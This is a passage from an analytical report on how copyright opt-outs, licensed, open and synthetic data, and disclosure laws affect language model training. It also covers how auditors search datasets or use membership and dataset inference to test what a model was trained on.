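The researchers also took the model trained without protected works and trained it further on particular kinds of text. Newspapers alone improved its results by 6.37%, nonfiction books alone by 3.22%, and the two together by 6.52%, while fiction worsened them by 1.40%. No control model received the same extra training on ordinary text, so some of the gains may come from training for longer. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the fiction model also trained for longer and got worse.

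Norwegian newspapers seem to have helped much more than the English-language news sites that Fan and colleagues removed. One likely reason is that much less has been written in Norwegian, so fewer other pages repeat what the newspapers contain. The Norwegian collection also included paywalled material that a web crawler would not have reached. Some rights holders later withdrew permission for newspapers that made up about a billion of the unprotected corpus's 40 billion words. New models trained without those newspapers performed about as well as the earlier ones.

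The benefit of protected works also nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral may have been trained on so much text that more added little, or that its undisclosed training data may already have included similar works. If it did, the result is weak evidence about what a model would lose without them.

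A Swedish study found that training on news articles produced large gains in knowledge, even in a model that had already been trained extensively. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) further trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture built around 8.5 billion tokens of articles from Bonnier News, the publisher where Borggren works. The model's score rose from 60.1 to 71.4 on a general-knowledge quiz and from 20.6 to 42.2 on a test of facts about Sweden. Its average on an existing set of general Swedish tests fell slightly, from 58.7 to 57.4, so those tests alone would not have shown the gains.

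Some of that gain comes from the other Swedish text in the mixture, including Wikipedia. In smaller trials, this text improved the quiz results in particular. But the contrast between the tests suggests another reason why Fan and colleagues found so little effect from news: their general tests include few questions that can be answered only from newspapers.

For English books, the evidence comes mostly from Books3, the pirated collection. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested models on 12,916 books by asking them to fill in missing names. They could not retrain commercial models, so they estimated the effect of including a book from the pattern of publication years in Books3. The models did better on books in the collection, and the gain was larger for less popular books. This fits the idea that other sources make up for missing text, since people quote and summarise famous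 books widely online.

*Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a response on the copyright scholar Matthew Sag's website, argues that the reported gain of 21% to 23% for some models depends on a very narrow definition of performance. This seems right, because recalling a character's name shows that a model has learned something about the book, but not that the book made it better at writing or reasoning. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models given further training without Books3 became worse at predicting text. That is broader evidence, but it still doesn't measure writing or reasoning.

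These results bear on Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution, under which an author has to show that copying protected books helped the model compete. The Norwegian fiction result is weaker evidence against such an author than it first appears, because the tests did not include writing stories and the model trained on fiction produced more varied text. That variety might help in a novel, but none of these studies tested novel writing.

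### Whether restrictions will cripple models

The claim that opt-outs will severely weaken AI models depends on four assumptions: that developers actually lose the opted-out data, that nothing else can replace it, that the loss makes models less capable, and that the loss grows with scale.

Developers that obey refusals lose fewer pages than you might expect from the number of blocked sites, because republished copies remain in the corpus and a licence can bring back some of the originals. Refusals matter more for new events, which no older crawl covers. For example, if the press and the council's website both refuse crawlers before a bridge reopens, a developer will have to rely on forums and blogs for text about the reopening.

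A page is easier to replace when more independent accounts of the same facts exist. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of short factual questions, dropped 809 of 2,664 questions because their source pages belonged to publishers that use AI opt-out controls. The paper notes that some niche answers might appear on very few websites. Dropping the questions respects the publishers, but it makes the test a poor measure of what models lose through opt-outs, because a gap is most likely on those questions.

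Text in other languages may be a poor substitute for opted-out data. Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence naming a subject, then looked at the facts their model still answered correctly in English. The model got 41.5% of those facts right in Persian when the subject was internationally known, but only 25.0% when the subject was from the Persian-speaking world, which was no better than a model that had never trained on Persian. If a few Hungarian news sites opt out, English coverage may therefore not make up for the loss, particularly on local matters.

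Most evidence that missing pages reduce capability concerns factual knowledge. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how developers investigated an 80-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to factual questions. They found web pages that were useful for answering the questions and confirmed that training on those pages raised the model's scores. Pages missing for any reason can therefore matter for larger models too. A chatbot with a search tool can look up some of what its model never learned, but a site that blocks training crawlers may also block the chatbot's requests. No experiment described here shows that opt-outs make a model worse at reasoning.

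In the scaling law, the term for data is separate from the term for model size, so the same cut in tokens raises the loss by the same amount for large and small models. The increase is smaller for larger corpora. Removing 8% of the tokens adds about 0.008 to the loss at 100 billion tokens and 0.002 at 15 trillion.

The loss of particular facts could still grow with larger models or longer training. A small model may learn nothing from a page that appears once in its training data, so leaving the page out makes no difference, but a larger model might have retained what it said. The medical experiment gives a slight hint that the loss grows with longer training. Including opted-out medical pages did not improve the biomedical research score after training on 100 billion tokens, but raised it by 1.6 points after 1.7 trillion. However, Fan and colleagues describe the gaps across Pinocchio as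 less prominent after longer training.

The evidence so far suggests that a developer obeying the robots.txt files of early 2025 could build a general English model with little or no measurable loss, but perhaps with gaps in medicine and in facts that few sites report. Someone would have to train two much larger models, one without the sites that opt out today, and test both on facts that only those sites report to find out whether the gaps grow.

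## Training on permitted, licensed and synthetic data

Several groups have trained complete models using only text they had some form of permission to use. None also trained the same model on unrestricted data at full size, so their results don't measure the data compliance gap. They do show how good a model a developer can build within the restrictions.

### What counts as permitted

"Permitted data" covers several standards, which differ in how much the owner has agreed to.

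| Standard | What the owner has agreed to | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public domain | Nothing, because copyright has expired or never applied | KL3M, a corpus consisting almost entirely of government documents |
| Open licence | Anyone may use, change and share the work for any purpose | The Common Pile and the Comma models trained on it; Common Corpus |
| Paid licence | One developer may use the work on agreed terms | News archives that OpenAI and Amazon pay for |
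| Not opted out | Nothing, but the owner has not refused | Apertus, a Swiss family of models |

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) applied the open-licence standard strictly. They rejected licences that forbid commercial use or changes, and tried to avoid "license laundering", in which someone republishes a protected work under a licence they had no right to grant. To find open text on the web, they searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons markers. A newspaper page with a freely licensed photograph beside a copyrighted article would pass that search, so they checked the 1,000 sites with the most text by hand and kept only those where everything was openly licensed. Open licences on datasets such as FineWeb cover the collection but not the individual articles, so they ignored those licences too.

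Text can meet one of these standards and fail another. The Common Pile includes Stack Exchange answers because users publish them under an open licence, but a filter based on robots.txt removes them because Stack Exchange blocks AI crawlers. The Common Pile could not include the bridge report, but Apertus could if the newspaper has never edited its robots.txt file.

The weakest standard assumes permission unless a site refuses, and most of the web carries no statement either way. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) considered two ways of filtering a large set of web pages with images. Excluding sites known to refuse AI crawlers removed about 2% of the set. Keeping only sites that appeared in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

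### Models trained on open licences

The Common Pile contains 7.6 terabytes of mainly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, parliamentary debates, books published before 1929 and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train two Comma models with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat models with the same size and token budget, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the tests. The 2-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2. These comparison models date from 2023 and early 2024, but Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model from 2025, did better than either Comma model on most tests.

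In a smaller experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of the training text by training otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. Models trained on FineWeb, which is unlicensed web text, did best on most tests. Those trained on the Common Pile did best on academic knowledge but clearly worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because the corpus has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports, which people rarely publish under an open licence.

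The Common Pile also beat the other openly licensed corpora on every test. One of these, Common Corpus, has about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, according to *Under the Influence* (2026). Kandpal and colleagues object that it does not record a licence for every document. KL3M is narrower because its makers reject Wikipedia's share-alike licence.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a smaller successor with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on the Common Pile as part of a method for reducing the copyright risk of other models. Models trained on openly licensed text can therefore be useful even where they are too weak to replace other models.

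### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released two Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. They used the same kind of retroactive robots.txt filter as Fan and colleagues, applying it to up to two million large sites and every crawl since 2013. They excluded a site if it blocked any AI crawler on a list, but kept its pages if they could not retrieve its robots.txt file. The filter reduced one English corpus from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and the multilingual corpus from 47 to 45 trillion.

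*Apertus* also breaks down the removed text by crawler. The counts are in characters and add up to far less than the total loss, so they are useful only as proportions. The shares overlap because many sites block several crawlers.

| Blocked crawler | Share of removed English text | Share of removed text in other languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 83% | 67% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 65% | 52% |
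| Google-Extended (Google) | 53% | 33% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 42% | 33% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 36% | 41% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent (Meta) | 17% | 10% |
| AI2Bot (Ai2) | 6% | 5% |

A developer that obeyed only the rules that sites set for its own crawler would lose much less data than the Apertus team did, especially if few site owners had heard of that crawler.

Text from a site that hasn't opted out may still be under copyright, so the team also tried to prevent memorisation. In their version of Goldfish loss, the training program skips about 2% of tokens when it scores the model's predictions. The preceding 50 tokens determine which ones it skips, so a repeated passage has the same gaps each time and the model is never trained to predict the full sequence. The team planted passages from public-domain books in the training data up to 128 times and found that the method effectively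 prevented word-for-word recall.

The table compares Apertus with other models from the same period, all before they were trained to follow instructions. INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

| Model | General language (average) | Knowledge (average) | INCLUDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 53.9 |
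| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 69.7 |

The small Apertus model is competitive, but the large one is well behind on knowledge and barely better than the small one. Missing pages may matter more to larger models, but a more mundane explanation is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Xu and colleagues later found that the large model trained better at twice the original rate, and concluded that the original rate had probably been too low.

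### Distance from the strongest models

Apertus 1.5, released in 2026, continues training both models under the same opt-out rules. The table gives scores for the larger model after instruction training, and all models answered without a separate reasoning stage. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are open-weight models from Google and Alibaba.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
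| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science; guessing gives 25) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| MATH | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |

The comparison includes no closed models, which Xu and colleagues describe as the most capable, so Apertus is further behind the best models than the table shows. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks that make Apertus less competitive.

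Differences in training compute explain some of the gap. Pretraining the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Comma used far less compute, and Qwen3 8B was trained on 18 times as many tokens as the longer Comma run.

But a lack of compute can't explain why Apertus trails Olmo. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is a sixth of what Apertus used. When both models reason before answering, Olmo 3.1 scores 78.8% on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, and Apertus 1.5 scores 21.7%.

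Post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and reason, probably accounts for much of that difference. The larger Apertus 1.5 model's average on 37 tests rose from 52.2% after the first post-training stage to 61.2% after the last. The choice of pretraining text also matters. After further pretraining on a mix with more mathematics and code, the larger model averaged 58.3% on reasoning, mathematics and code before post-training, compared with 42.6% for the first Apertus. The opt-out rules stayed the same, so they don't explain much of the earlier weakness. The missing pages may still have contributed, particularly on knowledge.

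### Repeating text, and when it runs out

A developer short of permitted text can train on it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. They found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text. Their formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text is

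D′ = U + 15.4 · U · (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

where *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text and 16 passes about 10.6, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16.4. The shorter Comma run aimed for at most six passes over any source. The longer run went through some sources 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues think a better mix would have improved it.

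Models memorise more of a text when it is repeated in training. This is harmless for public-domain text, but most open licences require credit to the author, which models rarely give when they reproduce a passage.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, the largest training runs would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate, though leading closed developers don't publish their figures.

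If training corpora double in size every year, losing 8% of the stock to opt-outs, the share Apertus measured, would make it run out only about six weeks sooner. Developers who accept only open licences have already reached their limit, since Common Corpus holds less than a seventh of the tokens used to train Apertus.

### Buying licences

The parties to licensing deals seldom publish prices, but journalists have reported some. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. In May 2024 *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 the *Journal* reported that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Some of this money pays for showing articles in a chatbot's answers, so these figures are not prices for training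 alone.

In 2024, HarperCollins offered its authors a deal to license their books for AI training for three years at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. At that price, licensing the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would cost about $1 billion. Anthropic's settlement, by comparison, came to about $3,100 a book.

Only the richest companies can buy at this scale. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying everyone who wrote a pretraining corpus would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. Publicly funded projects such as Apertus use no paywalled text. Small sellers also have trouble making deals, because negotiating for one local newspaper's bridge reports would probably cost a developer more than the reports are worth.

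### Whether synthetic text is clean

Synthetic text comes from a model, so no website owner can refuse its collection. Developers often use it for exercises whose answers they can check. In trials for Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues trained the smaller model on worked reasoning from larger models, keeping only examples that reached the known answer. With reasoning switched on, this training raised scores on mathematics tests by 7 to 18 points but lowered them by 12 to 14 points on two tests of following instructions. The drop occurred mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself in about a quarter of its own attempts at reasoning.

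If a model trained on a newspaper's report of a bridge closure writes a new paragraph about the closure in its own words, the newspaper has no copyright claim to that paragraph. If the model reproduces the reporter's sentences, the paragraph is still a copy, and it is harder to detect because it has no web address for an opt-out filter to match. Even without copying, synthetic text can pass on what a model learned from pages whose owners opted out. A developer that trained on this text would benefit from those pages while technically keeping a promise to respect opt-outs.

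Kandpal and colleagues exclude all model-written text because nobody has established whether a developer may freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. The Apertus team is less strict, especially in post-training. For pretraining, it removes web pages whose owners have opted out, but for post-training it uses reasoning written by larger models and feedback from a Qwen model whose training data is unpublished.

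Some developers' contracts also restrict how others may use their models' output. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil model, describes a rule that closed models such as Claude and GPT could write the user's side of training conversations but not the replies the model learned from. An audit still found closed-model text in two places. In one, Claude had rewritten 37 lines, including some replies, though the released model did not train on them. Another dataset carried an open licence although it was derived from a dataset that forbids commercial use.

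Synthetic text is a better substitute for exercises than for news. A larger model can generate a million arithmetic problems, but it can't supply the date of a bridge closure that wasn't in its training data.

### User data

Chatbot developers can see what their users ask and which answers they like, and social networks hold years of their users' posts. This favours companies with large platforms, such as Meta and X. The Apertus team has few users of its own to learn from, because downloaded models don't send conversations back. In September 2026 it arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, the Swiss company Proton's assistant, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

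### Smaller languages and specialised fields

The amount of text lost in each language depends on the standard for permitted data. Opt-outs removed about 4% of Apertus's multilingual training text, mainly in large European languages. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model scores 59.4% on exam questions in many languages, compared with 46.4% for Olmo 3 7B and 56.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

An open-licence rule would be much more restrictive. *The German Commons* (2025) gathers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, and German is one of the most common languages on the web. Four training passes over it would give about 616 billion tokens, well short of the shorter Comma run. Most languages have far less openly licensed text.

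Developers for small languages often have to create text from scans or by translation, so they depend on other people's software and its terms. Agaram's developers used two systems to read scanned Tamil. One system's licence treats a model trained substantially on its output as a derivative work, and the other's terms restrict training without written permission. The developers asked both owners for permission, but neither had granted it by 26 October 2026. Cooperation has worked better for Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. Apertus now translates into Romansh much better, and *Lia Rumantscha*, the language's umbrella organisation, said in October 2026 that its own translation system had helped.

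Medicine has similar difficulties even though many journals publish openly. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) used a dataset in which only 1,431 of 2,657 training articles had permissive licences. Its author could not find out whether a model trained on the rest could lawfully carry an open licence, and so kept the version trained on all the articles private. The licensing of the released version's training data is not fully verified either, because that version was developed from an earlier model and the author had not checked the licences of all the abstracts used to train it.

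### Whether provenance rules entrench large companies

Critics argue that strict rules on where data comes from protect the companies already in the lead. Those companies collected much of the web before sites began to refuse, while newcomers have to start with what remains. The leading companies can also pay for archives, employ lawyers to check sources and train on their own users' data. On this view, strict rules would do little to stop the largest developers from training on protected text, but would leave them with fewer competitors.

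Supporters of legal limits can point to Comma and Apertus, whose developers bought no archives. Compute is a bigger obstacle than data for most newcomers, and the Apertus team needed up to 4,096 specialised chips. Weak rules also hurt open developers more than secretive ones. Kandpal and colleagues note that copyright complaints forced the removal of the Pile, an earlier public corpus, while a company that never publishes its corpus avoids such complaints. Small developers can build on and publish shared, clearly licensed corpora.

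The critics are right about rules that make payment the normal route to permission, because large companies can afford the fees and most universities can't. They are also right about rules that restrict only new collection, because these leave early collectors with an advantage that nobody else can now gain. Requiring developers to apply refusals to copies they already hold, as the Apertus team did voluntarily, would remove much of that advantage. Some datasets already come with a similar requirement. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that users of The Stack v2, a large collection of computer code, must apply removal requests made after they downloaded it. For closed models, regulators could enforce such a requirement only if they could find out what was in the training data.

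## Auditing what a model was trained on

Regulators and rights holders can enforce a refusal only if they can find out what data the developer used. The Hungarian publisher Like Company, which sued Google, could not find this out, and Szpunar advised the Court to reject the questions about training partly for that reason.

An auditor can rely on the developer's disclosure, search the dataset, or test the model and infer what it was trained on from its behaviour. Disclosure depends on the developer's honesty. Searching the dataset gives the most reliable answer but requires access to the data. Testing requires only access to the model, but the answer is statistical and often wrong.

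### Public summaries in the EU

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, including open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
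| --- | --- | --- |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that exceeds 3% of all the public data used for that medium | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has licences, and for which media | Names of the sellers |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known | Names that are not |
| The developer's own crawls | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and all individual pages |
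| Users | Which of its services supplied data | The amount |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market | The output itself |

The developer must also report the total amount of text, but only by ticking one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a corpus a thousandth of the size.

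If the developer's own crawler copied the bridge report, the developer has to list the newspaper's domain only if it is in the top tenth. Small companies have to list even fewer domains. Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear how to measure the size of a site's content, or whether to count text, images and video separately. If the developer got the report from Common Crawl instead, it doesn't have to list any domains, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset. The newspaper could look for its pages in Common Crawl's archive, but it would not know whether the developer had filtered them out.

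The Commission defends these limits by citing the Act's preamble, which protects trade secrets and calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list. The Danish rights holders' group Rettighedsalliancen objects in *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force* that even a properly completed form gives too little information to enforce copyright.

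The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty by demanding information and corrections, and by fining a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

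The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These companies had either not published a summary or not answered earlier informal questions. The AI Office checks only whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, not whether a model learned from a particular work. If a developer left out an embarrassing dataset, an employee would be more likely to reveal it than a regulator reading the form. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

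Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, and none from the major providers. They wrote 242 questions for grading summaries on transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The table gives some of its grades, from A+ to F.

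| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) explains the low grades. In August, no provider had listed the sites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which of its crawls. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. For a closed model, the lab can't check the answers against the dataset.

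### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics. These include how they acquired and cleaned the data and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A newspaper could not tell from this list whether OpenAI had used its articles.

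xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), describes datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets in breach of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in breach of the First. There is something to the first argument even where the data comes from public web pages, because a competitor could learn from the choice and proportions of sources. But a summary as general as OpenAI's gives away very little of that.

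In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law, arguing that large technology companies otherwise control what the public can learn about their systems. The appeal was still pending in late October.

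Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that more detailed lists would help much. A list of sources doesn't show why a developer chose them or how its crawler decided which pages to fetch first, and these choices determine whose writing dominates the corpus. This is a good objection if the aim is to find out why a model serves some groups badly. The newspaper's question is simpler, and a complete list of domains would largely answer it.

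### Searching open datasets

Outsiders can check the contents of an open dataset. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the image dataset at issue in the Hamburg copyright case. He selected links using LAION's published scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe. He did not have to view any images, because software computed a fingerprint of each one and compared it with fingerprints of known abuse images. A Canadian child protection centre checked suspected matches.

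Thiel identified 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material among the roughly 5.85 billion in LAION-5B, or about one in 1.8 million, and outside checks confirmed 1,008. These are minimum figures because many links no longer worked and fingerprint matching can find only images that investigators already know about. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. The following August it published Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed after comparison with lists from child protection organisations. The removal did not affect models already trained on the original or copies that others had downloaded.

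Hong, Hutson and colleagues looked for personal information in about 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions, drawn from Common Crawl (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). That sample contained thousands of identity documents, including passports, driving licences and birth certificates, and more than 800 job applications that the researchers could match to real people online. If the rest is similar, the whole collection holds around 800,000 such applications.

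CommonPool's creators had used software to blur faces. In a sample of the dataset, researchers found more than 800 faces the software had missed, and they estimated that it had missed 102 million in the whole dataset. An estimate scaled up this far depends heavily on how typical the sample is, but even a tenth of that number would be a large failure. Blurring faces was a sensible precaution, but nobody would know how badly it worked if the creators had kept the dataset private.

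For text, the difficulty is searching trillions of tokens quickly. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Sorting puts every occurrence of a phrase in one block. To find the block, the program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. For 5 trillion tokens this takes about 42 steps, and a count comes back in a fraction of a second. Because the search matches text, searching for one of the reporter's sentences would also find a copy of the bridge report under an aggregator's address.

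Ai2's OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and displays the documents that contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report that this takes an average of 4.5 seconds per answer. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that document. The tool also misses sources that the model has paraphrased.

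Outsiders can run these searches only on datasets that developers publish, so the developers who publish also get the blame. LAION had to withdraw its dataset, while companies that scraped the same web in private may hold the same images and face no such audit. The European form includes a question about how developers remove illegal content, but the AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse images. Audits of published datasets give developers another reason, besides copyright complaints, to keep their data secret. The best argument for publishing is that it let outsiders find the links, so LAION could remove them.

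### Testing the model for a single document

When the dataset is secret, an auditor can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. Most such tests rely on the model predicting its training text slightly better than other text. The auditor runs the bridge report through the model, computes a score from the probabilities the model gives each token, and concludes that the report was in the training data if the score passes a threshold.

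Three numbers describe how well a test works:

- The **true positive rate** is the share of members it correctly flags.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of non-members it wrongly flags.
- The **AUC**, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A test with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the articles it flags. Suppose a news agency tests 100,000 articles, of which the developer used 500 for training. The test has a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 150 of the 500 used articles and 995 of the 99,500 unused ones. Only about 13% of the 1,145 flagged articles were in the training data. If the developer had used half of the 100,000 articles, the same test would flag 15,000 used articles and 500 unused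 ones, and about 97% of its flags would be correct. The agency can't tell which case applies because it doesn't know how many articles the developer used.

Some early tests seemed to work quite well on large language models. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), Shi, Ajith and colleagues averaged the probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a passage, since a text from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely tokens. They reached an average AUC of about 0.7 on a benchmark built from Wikipedia. The texts treated as training data were older articles, and the rest described events from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have been trained on.

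This design makes it possible to separate members from non-members without consulting a model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) did so on this and similar benchmarks using only features of the text, such as the dates it mentioned, and outperformed the published tests. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore mean only that the test can recognise old articles.

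Without the date difference, the tests barely beat guessing in most settings. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found this in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, using models with up to 12 billion parameters and a public corpus whose held-out part came from the same sources as the rest. Developers train on huge corpora and usually show the model each text only a few times, so one article has only a slight effect on the model. Texts outside the training data also share many phrases with texts in it, such as wording from the council's notice that the bridge report quotes, which makes it hard even to define "not in the training data".

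In a stronger test, the auditor trains many reference models, some with the article and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. Outsiders can't use this test on commercial models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports results for models with up to 1 billion parameters. The test did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings.

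Zhang, Das and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). It runs as follows:

1. To accuse a developer, an auditor needs to know how often the test would flag this article if the developer had not trained on it.
2. Finding out would require the same model trained without the article, which only the developer could produce, at enormous cost.
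3. Auditors therefore estimate the rate from other articles that the model can't have seen.
4. Those articles differ in date, subject or style, so the test may flag them more or less often than it would flag this one.
5. The false positive rate is therefore unknown, and a positive result proves nothing.

The conclusion is a little too strong. An auditor who had very similar articles that the model wasn't trained on could make a reasonable estimate, and courts accept evidence that falls short of proof. But a newspaper rarely has such articles, because it published everything it wrote at the time and its later articles mention later events.

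### Testing whole collections and planting markers

In dataset inference, an auditor detects a faint trace of training by averaging scores over many documents. Suppose training on an article raises its score by a tenth of the standard deviation across articles. The AUC would be about 0.53, too low to tell whether any one article was used. With 5,000 articles that the developer may have used and 5,000 that it can't have, the average difference would be five times its standard error. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries.

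In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues combined several membership tests in this way and correctly identified which parts of a public corpus a model had trained on, with no false positives. The owner has to supply unpublished text of the same kind, such as drafts, for comparison. This requirement is the method's weakness, because averaging magnifies every difference between the published and unpublished text. If published articles are better edited than drafts, comparing 5,000 of each will reveal the editing as clearly as the training. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), Zhao, Maini and colleagues generated the comparison text with a language model and corrected for the differences this introduced. This helps owners who have no drafts, but the result depends on the correction.

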